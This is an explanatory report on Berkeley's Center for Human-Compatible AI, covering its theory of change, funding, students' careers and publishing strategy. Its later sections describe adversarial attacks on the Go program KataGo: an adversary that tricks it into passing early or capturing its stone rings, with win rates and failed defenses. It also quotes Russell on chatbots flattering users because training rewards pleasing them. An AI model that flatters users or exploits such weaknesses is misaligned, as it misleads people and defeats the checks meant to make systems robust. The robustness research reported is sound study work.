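# How university alignment centers aim to make AI safer through students and research norms

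## What an academic alignment center is and how it expects to have an effect

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. Much of this work happens inside frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent nonprofits also do some of it, for instance by testing those companies' models for dangerous abilities. An academic alignment center is a faculty-led university group whose stated purpose is alignment research and training. Its members write papers and teach students, but they do not normally decide how a company builds a model or whether it releases one.

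An academic alignment center needs to explain how its work will affect the AI systems that people use. Charities and their funders call this kind of explanation a theory of change. It sets out the steps by which an organization expects its activities to produce the outcome it wants, so that outsiders can check each step. For example, a job-training charity might expect its courses to teach skills, employers to value those skills, and graduates to earn more as a result. An evaluator could find that the courses are excellent but that employers ignore them. A plan with several steps can also be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to work. If each of five steps had a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan would have about a 17% chance.

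Academic centers expect to make AI safer by shaping the field through students, publications and the norms of the discipline. Laboratories and nonprofits mostly expect to have a direct effect, when someone applies research, tests or decisions to the most capable systems. The main example of the field-shaping approach is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016.

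### How a university research group works

Academic computer science is organized around professors and the people they supervise. The professor raises the money and makes the final decisions about research direction, while PhD students do most of the hands-on work. In the United States, a doctorate usually takes five or six years, and the student lives on a stipend paid from the supervisor's funds, from teaching or from an outside fellowship, like the one described in CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024). Postdoctoral researchers have finished a doctorate and hold a temporary post while they look for a permanent one. CHAI's *Our People* page lists several whom Russell mentors himself. A center brings several professors together under one name. They each keep their own students but share seminars, a few staff and some of the money.

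Government agencies mostly fund research through grants. A professor proposes a project, other scientists review it, and the agency expects a budget and reports. A gift comes with fewer conditions, so the professor can spend it on whatever looks promising. CHAI has been funded mainly by gifts, though philanthropic funders tend to call their payments grants even when the university counts them as gifts. Donors can send a check to the UC Berkeley Foundation with the center's name on the memo line, according to CHAI's *Donate* page. The center held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with money from the US National Science Foundation (Russell, 2023, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*).

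Some of CHAI's support bypasses the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, employs people who work at CHAI, including Russell's assistant. In 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on humanity's long-term survival, gave CHAI $799,000 and gave BERI another $247,000 for its collaboration with CHAI (CHAI, 2020). Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI after hearing from professors and students that the center lacked engineering help.

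Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences and less often in journals. The most important conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers read each full paper, and the organizers reject most submissions. A hiring committee with hundreds of applicants cannot read everyone's work, so it relies on acceptances as a sign that experts have checked it, along with citations and letters from senior people. Company research groups recruit in much the same way. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) presents four of CHAI's alumni and lists each one's number of papers, number of citations and h-index, which is the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each.

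This arrangement gives reviewers a lot of power over what students dare to study. A student who spends two years on a question that reviewers regard as science fiction may have nothing to show a hiring committee. A question has legitimacy when reviewers, hiring committees and funders accept it as proper research in the discipline. A center that wants many people to work on alignment may have more reason to care about legitimacy than about any single result.

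### What CHAI is

CHAI states on its *About* page that its goal is to develop the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". That goal applies to a whole discipline rather than to a product or a particular model. Russell was well placed to attempt this because he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which, by his 2020 count, almost 1,500 universities used.

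CHAI began as a partnership of three universities. At Berkeley, Russell's colleagues were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from Michigan. Four years later, Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, roughly 25 PhD students, a few postdocs, many undergraduates and interns, and a staff of 5. The center is part of the much larger Berkeley AI Research Lab, so its students work alongside people with no particular interest in alignment. Its current size is harder to determine because its staff page is outdated and still lists one professor's move to Princeton in July 2018 as upcoming.

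CHAI wants the field to give up what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers design a machine to optimize a fixed objective, assuming they know the objective completely and correctly. One of his examples is a social media feed that maximizes "engagement", which it can increase at the expense of things people care about. In CHAI's alternative, the assistance game, the machine serves a human's preferences while uncertain what they are, and learns about them from the human's behavior. Because it might be wrong about what the person wants, the machine has a reason to act cautiously and to let itself be switched off.

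Russell still recommends the idea. In *TI pioneer*, an interview for ERR Novaator's Estonian readers, he said chatbots tend to flatter people because their training rewards them for pleasing the user. As a remedy, he suggested a system that is never fully certain of its goal.

### Why a funder chose a university

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI and published its reasons. It expected the center to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps build a career on it. It thought researchers already committed to the subject might spend more time on it and do better work. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. These reasons concern people, research time and academic standing, and don't cover how the center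 would affect companies or the systems they sell.

Open Philanthropy's study of how philanthropists build new academic fields also supported the choice. Its impression was that paying for new academic centers is "a very common part" of the successful attempts. But the grant page doesn't give the number of failed attempts, and if most of those also included new centers, the pattern would be little evidence that centers help. Russell was another reason for the choice, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it regarded him as a good communicator with a good reputation in the field.

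Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. The grant averaged only about $1.1 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Open Philanthropy understood that existing commitments would take up most of this money. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, partly because it thought such awards were very competitive.

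Unusually for a donor, Open Philanthropy also wrote down a forecast. It gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisors would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. The spending condition was not guaranteed, since the grant averaged only a little over half that amount per year. The reputation condition was lenient, since it required only one advisor's approval and the funder picked the advisors. CHAI could have met both conditions without changing how anyone outside it did research, so the forecast was a test of whether CHAI would become a viable organization.

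### Who has paid for it since

Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. That is about $2.4 million a year, twice the earlier rate but still about a third of the $7 million Russell had once pictured. In June 2022, EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* entry listed over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of that total. This share is rough, because the tally leaves out several smaller sponsors and its number for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is below the single gift that CHAI had announced in 2020, but CHAI clearly depended on one funder.

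Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021, so its term would have ended around January 2026, unless a revision of the amount in April 2024 also changed the dates. It is unclear who has funded CHAI since then, as no second renewal has been well publicized, though there may have been an unannounced one. The center is still running, and it planned a four-day retreat in June 2026 for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers. The announcement, CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), names no sponsor.

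In January 2026 CHAI's website credited Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research center. That list may be out of date, because it still used Open Philanthropy's old name. CHAI is not among the recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), but the fund describes that list as incomplete. The latest annual report in the CHAI website's menu covers May 2022 to May 2023.

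Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was funding individual Berkeley laboratories. It recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing power in Jacob Steinhardt's group. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* dates the award to May 2025. In February 2025 it gave $775,000 to the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, which copies the funder's records. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* also lists a grant of $1,050,000 over two years to BERI for interns at CHAI. A plausible guess is that the center now runs on some mixture of leftover gifts, smaller donations and money attached to particular professors. This matters for the pathway because a PhD student needs five or six years of support, and a center without a long commitment behind it can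 promise less.

### From students to safer systems

CHAI has not published its theory of change as a single diagram or list. Its reports and its funder's reasoning fit a chain of five links:

1. The center trains students in alignment research.
2. Their papers enter mainstream machine learning venues.
3. The norms of the discipline shift.
4. Researchers and companies build AI differently.
5. The systems that companies deploy are safer.

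CHAI states the first two links explicitly. In 2020, Russell listed alumni he considered likely to make substantial contributions to alignment, and he described the courses, seminars and supervision available to every student. He also wrote that, because solutions "are irrelevant if they are ignored", the center had sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so that its ideas would not stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

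He also states the third link, in two easily confused versions. In the first, AI safety becomes respectable. He believed that CHAI's papers had already helped with this, and legitimacy is among the center's declared goals for the research community. In the second, CHAI's own model becomes "the normal approach" in the mainstream. The first could happen without the second, since a field might accept that alignment is a serious problem but work on it with methods unrelated to assistance games. Whether that would count as success depends on whether CHAI's main contribution was to raise the problem or to propose a solution.

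Russell's account differs from the chain at the fourth link, where a change in academic norms is supposed to change what companies do. He thought the AI community was unlikely to abandon the standard model "unless and until" someone showed convincingly that the new model could replace it in practice. He expected better working systems to persuade the field, and industry in particular, and suggested starting with recommender systems, digital assistants, personal robots and financial advisors. The idea that academic norms change company behavior is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since companies hire from the same PhD programs and read the same proceedings, but they also answer to customers and competitors, who do not enforce those norms.

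Ten years after CHAI was founded, Russell did not think the industry had accepted his view. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he told an audience in February 2026 that developers still build more capable systems first and try to add safety afterwards, which "just absolutely doesn't work". He is judging companies against his own proposal, so this is good evidence that they have not adopted it but much weaker evidence that CHAI changed nothing. Measuring the center's effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and a founder's impression of the industry is not enough to do that.

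The fifth link is almost entirely inferred. CHAI's stated goal is AI that humans can control even when it matches or exceeds their own decision-making, and Russell claims that machines built on his principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions". For this work to make products safer, those conditions must hold outside the proofs, and companies must use the methods in their most capable systems. A change in what professors and reviewers consider good research does not guarantee either.

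CHAI also tries to influence policy directly, which bypasses most of this chain. Russell and his colleagues have advised governments since the center's early years, and by 2023 Russell reported working extensively on draft regulation in the European Union and the United States and meeting with the staff of several US senators. A law requiring companies to prove their systems safe could change what they build even if academic norms stayed the same. Success by this route would depend less on training students and much more on the standing of a few senior professors.

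## How students are recruited, trained and placed

### Getting in

Anyone who wants to do a PhD at CHAI has to apply to Berkeley. Several CHAI professors sit on the Berkeley AI Research Lab's own admissions committee. Emma Pierson, one of the center's faculty, asks prospective students in her entry on CHAI's *Our People* page to apply to the university and mention her name.

Russell (2020) wrote in *Progress Report 2020* that the committee had seen a growing number of applicants name CHAI in their statements, though he gave no figures. That fall, a record six new PhD students joined the center to work with him and Anca Dragan, and he planned only a "modest expansion" from there.

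The expansion doesn't seem to have happened. In September 2026 CHAI's web page listed 20 current PhD students, compared with roughly 25 that Russell counted in 2020. Five of the 20 started in fall 2020, and no more than four started in any later year. Only one started in fall 2025, though the page is outdated and may omit some recent arrivals.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI also recruits through internships. It usually takes about seven interns a year, according to *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a report by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge. Some interns are students, and others have technical jobs and want to move into safety research. Each works on a project with someone at the center, often a PhD student. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li were all interns who later returned as PhD students. A summer of joint work gives a professor much better evidence than an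 application essay before committing to a student for five or six years.

Several students have also won outside fellowships, which reduce how much financial support the center has to promise. Alyssa Li Dayan won one from the Hertz Foundation, and Cassidy Laidlaw has one from a US defense program. Rachel Freedman and Karim Abdel Sadek won fellowships for PhD students who work on cooperation between AI systems and people. CHAI announced Freedman's award in November 2024, when she was in her sixth year.

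### What the training consists of

Russell described four formal activities, open to undergraduates and interns as well as PhD students. They include advising by Russell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, the mathematician Andrew Critch, affiliated professors and older graduate students. They also include two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Outside speakers have included Catherine Olsson, then at OpenAI, and Cynthia Rudin of Duke.

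Students can also take or help teach graduate courses written for the center, and by 2020 there had been three:

- *Human-Compatible AI*, which Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016.
- *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Critch and Russell taught in fall 2018.
- *Foundations for Beneficial AI*, which Russell taught in spring 2020 with two philosophers, Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday, and an economist, Shachar Kariv.

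Three courses in four years is a small program for a university department. The courses may have been valuable partly as advertising, because Russell credits them with attracting students such as Smitha Milli, Jaime Fernández Fisac and Neel Alex. The graduate students who helped design and teach the courses also told him that the work had forced them to understand the field better.

The fourth activity is choosing and supervising interns. PhD students said it helped their own research and taught them to manage people. Most doctoral programs teach very little management, but new professors and founders of research organizations need those skills immediately.

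CHAI's graduate students rated all of this below the informal side of the center. They valued mentoring one another, arguing productively, sharing a purpose, being free to choose research for moral reasons, and having daily contact with the rest of the Berkeley AI Research Lab. CHAI deliberately shared a 14,000-square-foot floor with the lab until the pandemic. The students' opinions were relayed by Russell, their director, in a report on the center's achievements, so they are weak evidence of how good the training is. They are better evidence of which parts matter most, since Russell had no obvious reason to play down his own courses and seminars. If the students are right, another university could not get the same effect just by copying the syllabus, and would need enough like-minded students in one building, next to a strong group of ordinary AI researchers.

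CHAI has trained research engineers and postdocs as well as PhD students. The engineers write and run the code for experiments. Two of them left in 2021, Cody Wild for Google and Steven Wang for a master's degree in Zurich. Some postdocs go on to become professors. Karthika Mohan, for example, came to CHAI from UCLA and went on to Oregon State University.

### Where the graduates go

Russell has reported placements three times, but the lists need correcting before they can be added together. Of the four alumni he singled out in 2020, three had faculty posts and one was joining DeepMind. In *CHAI Progress Report 2022*, Russell (2022) stated that six students had finished their PhDs between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Two of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah, had already appeared in the 2020 list. The six also included Mohan, who took a job at Oregon State, but CHAI's announcement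 of her move makes clear that she was never a CHAI student, which leaves five. Russell then reported four completions for the year to April 2023.

| List | University | Frontier laboratory | Nonprofit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2020, selected alumni | 3 professors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russell, 2022, without Mohan | 1 professor, 2 postdocs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Russell, 2023 | 1 professor, 1 postdoc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
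| All three, counting each person once | 4 professors, 3 postdocs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Latest known job of all 18 former students | 4 professors, 1 postdoc | 5 | 5 | 3 |

In the fourth row, seven of CHAI's 11 graduates stayed in academia, four as professors and three as postdocs. Two of the postdocs have since left. Thomas Krendl Gilbert runs a company called Hortus AI, and Vael Gates works for FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Two of the professors spent a year in a company before starting their posts, Fisac at the self-driving firm Waymo and Hadfield-Menell at Facebook, so counting strictly by first job would move them to the last column.

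The bottom row adds seven people who appear on CHAI's website but not in Russell's three lists. Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins left in 2024 for OpenAI, where Toyer joined the model safety team. Scott Emmons is at Google DeepMind and Milli is at Meta. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Lawrence Chan works at METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. CHAI's entries for Chan and Filan still describe them as doctoral students, so one or both may have left without finishing.

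The total of 18 is best read as a minimum because the record is incomplete. Russell's 2022 figures stop in December 2021 and his next ones start in May 2022, so they omit anyone who finished in the four months between. Hendrycks and Milli both left in 2022 and may be among those omitted. For later years, the only source for placements is CHAI's people page, which is outdated, so more recent graduates could also be missing.

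Even so, ten of the 18 known former students now work at frontier laboratories or safety nonprofits, which try to affect advanced AI directly, while five work at universities. CHAI's theory of change relies on shaping an academic field, and students contribute less to that than the early placements suggested. Their move to these organizations isn't a failure from the point of view of safety, though, and it may be the quickest way for the center's ideas to reach companies.

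Not all graduates who join AI laboratories work on alignment. Shah and Toyer work on safety teams. Michael Dennis, at Google DeepMind, works on generating training environments automatically so that AI systems learn faster and handle unfamiliar situations better, which could improve both safety and capability. Thanard Kurutach wrote a thesis on planning and went to Cruise, a self-driving company.

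Founders Pledge wrote that alumni had "placed very well", citing Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Those are where the four people on Russell's 2020 list went, and he had picked them because they were doing well. Founders Pledge also relied on research by staff at Open Philanthropy, which was CHAI's main funder, so its recommendation adds little independent evidence.

### Three careers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 after a master's degree at MIT, and Dragan, Abbeel and Russell supervised him. His research turned toward safety there. In 2016 he and his supervisors published the first mathematical version of the assistance game, in which a person can actively teach the robot. A year later they showed that an uncertain robot is more likely to let a person switch it off, even when it could disable the switch, because the person's decision to press it is evidence that the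 robot was about to do something bad.

He also ran workshops on reliable and aligned machine learning at NeurIPS and ICML between 2016 and 2018, and advised graduate students elsewhere who wanted to work on safety. When MIT hired him, Russell wrote that he was, as far as CHAI knew, the first person to get a faculty job at a major university with a job talk about misalignment and CHAI's new model of AI. Hiring committees give job talks a lot of attention, so if Russell is right, one leading department had decided by 2020 that alignment was a respectable specialty for a new professor, or at least didn't hold it against a candidate with 33 publications.

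At MIT, he has kept working with researchers at Berkeley. In 2022, he, Russell, Dragan and the PhD student Micah Carroll published an ICML paper on recommender systems that change what their users want, and on ways to penalize the systems for doing so. Julian Yocum, whom he advised at MIT, went to Berkeley in 2024 to start a PhD at CHAI.

Rohin Shah started his PhD in 2014 with Ras Bodik, a specialist in programming languages. He worked on program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do. In fall 2017, at the start of his fourth year, he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI.

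In his best-known research there, he studied what a machine can learn about people's preferences from the state of the world before it has seen anyone act. This is possible because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. For example, a robot that finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of a busy table can infer that people have been careful to avoid it. This gives a formal reason for a machine to be wary of disturbing things. Russell predicted that the paper, published at ICLR in 2019, would come to be considered foundational.

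Shah also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers and a team of 12, who had summarized almost 1,500 papers. The usual academic measures don't count this work. Shah had seven publications and 72 citations, far fewer than Hadfield-Menell. DeepMind hired him anyway, as a research scientist on its technical safety team for artificial general intelligence. The company may have valued his judgment and knowledge of the field, which citation counts don't fully reflect. He stayed in touch with CHAI after leaving, and in 2021 he published more papers with its students and a former intern.

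Adam Gleave arrived in 2017 from a master's program at Cambridge. With Dennis, Wild and others, he showed that an AI player trained by trial and error can look strong and still lose to an opponent whose behavior seems random. The opponent wins through learned movements that confuse the other player, rather than by playing well. Gleave and a larger group later found a similar way to defeat Go programs that could beat any human. Russell described the winning method as "a silly strategy that no human would fall for" and took it as a sign that such programs don't really understand the game.

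While he was still a student, Gleave supervised interns, including Jenner and Eric Michaud, who worked with him on making a machine's learned goals easier to interpret. He also wrote papers with researchers at the big laboratories. Around the time he finished his PhD, in 2023, he founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Russell introduced that year as a new research company focused on AI safety. It seems to have grown out of the way Gleave already worked, which was with several junior people on experiments to find failures in AI systems. Gates, another former CHAI student, now runs its community work.

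### How one professor could become many

A common argument for training academics is that professors, unlike researchers at companies, train new researchers as well as doing their own work, and some of those researchers become professors themselves. An illustrative calculation shows how large this effect could be and how easily it could fail.

Suppose a professor trains 20 PhD students over about fifteen years, and one in ten becomes a professor who keeps the subject. Each professor is then succeeded by two:

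successors = students trained × share who become professors and keep the subject = 20 × 0.10 = 2

After 15 years there are two successors, after 30 years four, and after 45 years eight. The first three generations train 20, 40 and 80 students, or 140 in all.

The one-in-ten figure is the product of three shares. Suppose 30% of graduates look for an academic career, half of those get a permanent post, and two-thirds of those who get one keep working on the subject. The result is 10%. If companies offer better salaries and more computing power, the first share falls, and so does the result.

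| Graduates who try for an academic career | Successors per professor | Students trained in 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 140 |
| 15% | 1 | 60 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 35 |

At 15%, professors only replace themselves, so the subject survives but doesn't spread. Below that, it dies out unless people come in from elsewhere. A drop from 30% to 15% might be hard to notice in any one year's graduating class, but it means the number of professors stays flat instead of doubling every fifteen years.

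Four of CHAI's 18 known former students, or 22%, are professors. That rate would give each professor more than four successors if all four keep working on the subject, but whether they do depends on how broadly it is defined. Russell judged that 33 of the 44 papers Dorsa Sadigh had written since July 2016 bore directly on CHAI's goals, as did 12 of Fisac's 21. Much of that work concerns robots and self-driving cars that have to predict what people will do. A narrower definition, limited to research on keeping very capable systems under human control, might include only Hadfield-Menell. One in 18 would give each professor about 1.1 successors, barely enough for replacement. Berkeley graduates are also unusually likely to get faculty jobs, and their own students at other universities may be less likely to get them.

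The process has reached a second generation in at least one case. Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017 and went to Stanford, where she supervised Erdem Biyik, who works on robots that learn from human feedback. He finished his doctorate in 2022, spent about a year at Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. That took about six years, much less than the fifteen in the calculation, but the calculation uses an average across a professor's students, and the first will always finish earlier than average.

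Eight of the 18 CHAI alumni work for companies, including the five at frontier laboratories. The two that CHAI lists as leaving in 2024 both went to OpenAI. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are weak evidence against the hope that alumni will train more researchers.

The calculation leaves out some of what those graduates do. A researcher at a laboratory can supervise interns and write papers that professors assign to their students, and an organization like FAR.AI or MATS can train people without awarding degrees. The calculation also weights every year equally, although students who graduate in the 2050s may be too late to affect the most important systems.

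### Would they have worked on alignment anyway?

A center shouldn't get credit for a career that would have gone the same way without it, so the strongest evidence of its influence comes from people who arrived with other plans. Hadfield-Menell turned to safety at Berkeley, and Fisac became interested through Russell's 2016 course. Sadigh was in another professor's laboratory and came to know CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan. Dennis had worked in theoretical computer science. None of them seems to have picked Berkeley to work on alignment, and each could plausibly have had a successful career in another area of computer science.

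Three of the four professors in CHAI's record are better evidence for the influence of a committed senior academic than for that of a funded center. Sadigh started her PhD in 2012, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac started theirs in 2013, three years before CHAI existed. Fisac took the course in spring 2016, and the first paper on assistance games came out that June, two months before the founding grant. Russell and his colleagues probably changed these students' minds, and they would have been at Berkeley with or without a center. The grant may still have mattered by paying for later work and giving it an institutional base.

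Students who came later had often decided to work on AI safety before they arrived. Filan had already worked on the problem of AI systems that rewrite their own goals. Freedman had co-founded an Oxford society that discussed threats to human survival. Jenner arrived as an intern who wanted to use his career to make AI go well. The growing number of applicants who named CHAI shows that the center attracted people, but someone who writes about alignment in a PhD application has a fair chance of finding a way to work on it somewhere.

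Shah's switch from programming languages is the most instructive case because it supports both sides. CHAI says he joined after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, so the center can't claim to have converted him. He might have finished his original PhD and gone straight to a safety team, perhaps a little sooner. But a student three years into a doctorate can't easily change fields without a supervisor who will take him and colleagues who know the new subject. CHAI was on the same campus and could offer both. He then spent about three years on alignment before going to DeepMind, and during that time he wrote the papers and built the newsletter that made him known. CHAI can most plausibly be credited with giving him a much better start in a field he had already chosen.

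The same reasoning may apply to many of the others, and it was probably strongest in the early years. Open Philanthropy had found no one equal to Russell in 2016, so a student who didn't study at Berkeley had few other places to go. A student in 2026 can choose among several university groups, training programs and company teams, so losing CHAI would matter less to them.

Berkeley has a limited number of places, so a student who joins CHAI may take one that would otherwise have gone to someone in ordinary machine learning. The alignment field gains a researcher if the CHAI student switched to alignment after arriving, but not if they would have worked on it at another university anyway. The number of CHAI graduates therefore doesn't show how many researchers the center has added to the field.

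A fairer test would compare applicants whom CHAI's professors narrowly admitted with similar applicants whom they narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were working on alignment five or ten years later. Berkeley presumably has the records. But CHAI's largest reported intake was six new students in a year, so the test would need many years of admissions to detect an effect unless it was very large.

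## What publishing in mainstream venues gains and costs

CHAI aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences because it wanted its model of AI to become normal practice. The targets Russell named in 2020 included NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, a general AI conference, one on reasoning under uncertainty and one on human-robot interaction.

An alternative to mainstream venues is to write for the safety community directly, as many alignment researchers do on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They can publish an idea there the day they have it and get comments from people who already care about the problem. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a post for that community, recommends making the best forum ideas accessible to academics, who mostly read papers or preprints.

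### How a paper gets accepted and read

Authors submit an anonymous manuscript by a fixed deadline. The organizers assign it to several reviewers, many of them young researchers, who score it and write comments. The authors can answer the comments, the reviewers briefly discuss the paper, and a more senior researcher recommends whether to accept it. Authors whose paper is rejected usually revise it and submit it to another conference a few months later.

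Luck plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS gave 10% of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected if they had chosen at random. A professor with dozens of papers can withstand some unlucky rejections, but a student with three or four may not be able to.

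Most authors also post a preprint, so other researchers often hear about a paper from colleagues or on social media and read it months before the conference. Acceptance then mainly adds a review by strangers and a line on the author's CV. Researchers who find a paper helpful cite it, run its code or try to beat its results, but few papers are used this way. Among papers that appeared at twelve major AI conferences in 2016, the most-cited 1% received about 53% of the citations, and the bottom half received under 3%. A center can therefore place many papers in the best venues and still influence very few people.

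### A theorem that began outside the university

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, asked how two AI systems with different owners could trust each other. Suppose two programs play a game once, and each can read the other's code. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. A careful programmer might write the rule "Cooperate if you can prove that the other program will cooperate with you." This looks circular, because each program's choice depends on the other's.

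Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, breaks the circle. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem covers any statement P for which one can prove that □P implies P:

if □P → P is provable, then P is provable.

Let P be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it, conclude that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate too, making P true. This argument proves that if P is provable, then P is true, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. The programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

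The argument assumes that the programs can search forever. A real program has to stop after checking, say, every proof of up to k symbols, and the ordinary theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof the program needs is that short. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. The length of the necessary proof grows much more slowly than k, so once k is large enough, the programs find the proof before they have to stop.

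Researchers at MIRI had conjectured this result, but Russell wrote that it was hard to formalize rigorously enough for peer review. Critch started the formal version at MIRI and took it through review after he joined CHAI. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

The paper is a good example of an argument in *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post, that publishing forces researchers to be concrete and gives them tight feedback. It turned an attractive idea about trust between machines into a theorem with stated conditions that logicians could check. But CHAI most wanted to persuade machine learning researchers, and the paper appeared in a logic journal rather than at a machine learning conference. Its programs also reason by formal proof, which today's neural networks do not. The paper is evidence that academic review can improve alignment research, but it provides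 little evidence about whether such research can change machine learning.

### From simulated robots to Go

*Adversarial Policies*, the ICLR paper in which Adam Gleave and others used strange movements to beat simulated robots, was much closer to the mainstream. MIT Technology Review covered it, and Russell hoped it would get researchers to pay more attention to how systems behave in the worst case. The robots were below human level, though, so they might have lost simply because they weren't very good.

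Go was a way to test that explanation, because the best Go programs are far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move. The researchers estimated that 4,096 visits already made it much stronger than the best humans.

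KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their own program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so they started it against an early version. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that used more search.

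The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

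They trained a second adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
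|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, and it beats KataGo only because it has found a specific weakness.

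Humans can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

### What the defenses failed to stop

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded within weeks of the first preprint. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began in positions where the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the improved versions, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

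Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's defense and two defenses of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, so that the defender would see many kinds of attack. In the other, they switched to a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. Wu had suggested that KataGo's network used local patterns to judge whether a group was safe, which might fail for a large ring.

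| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's training positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
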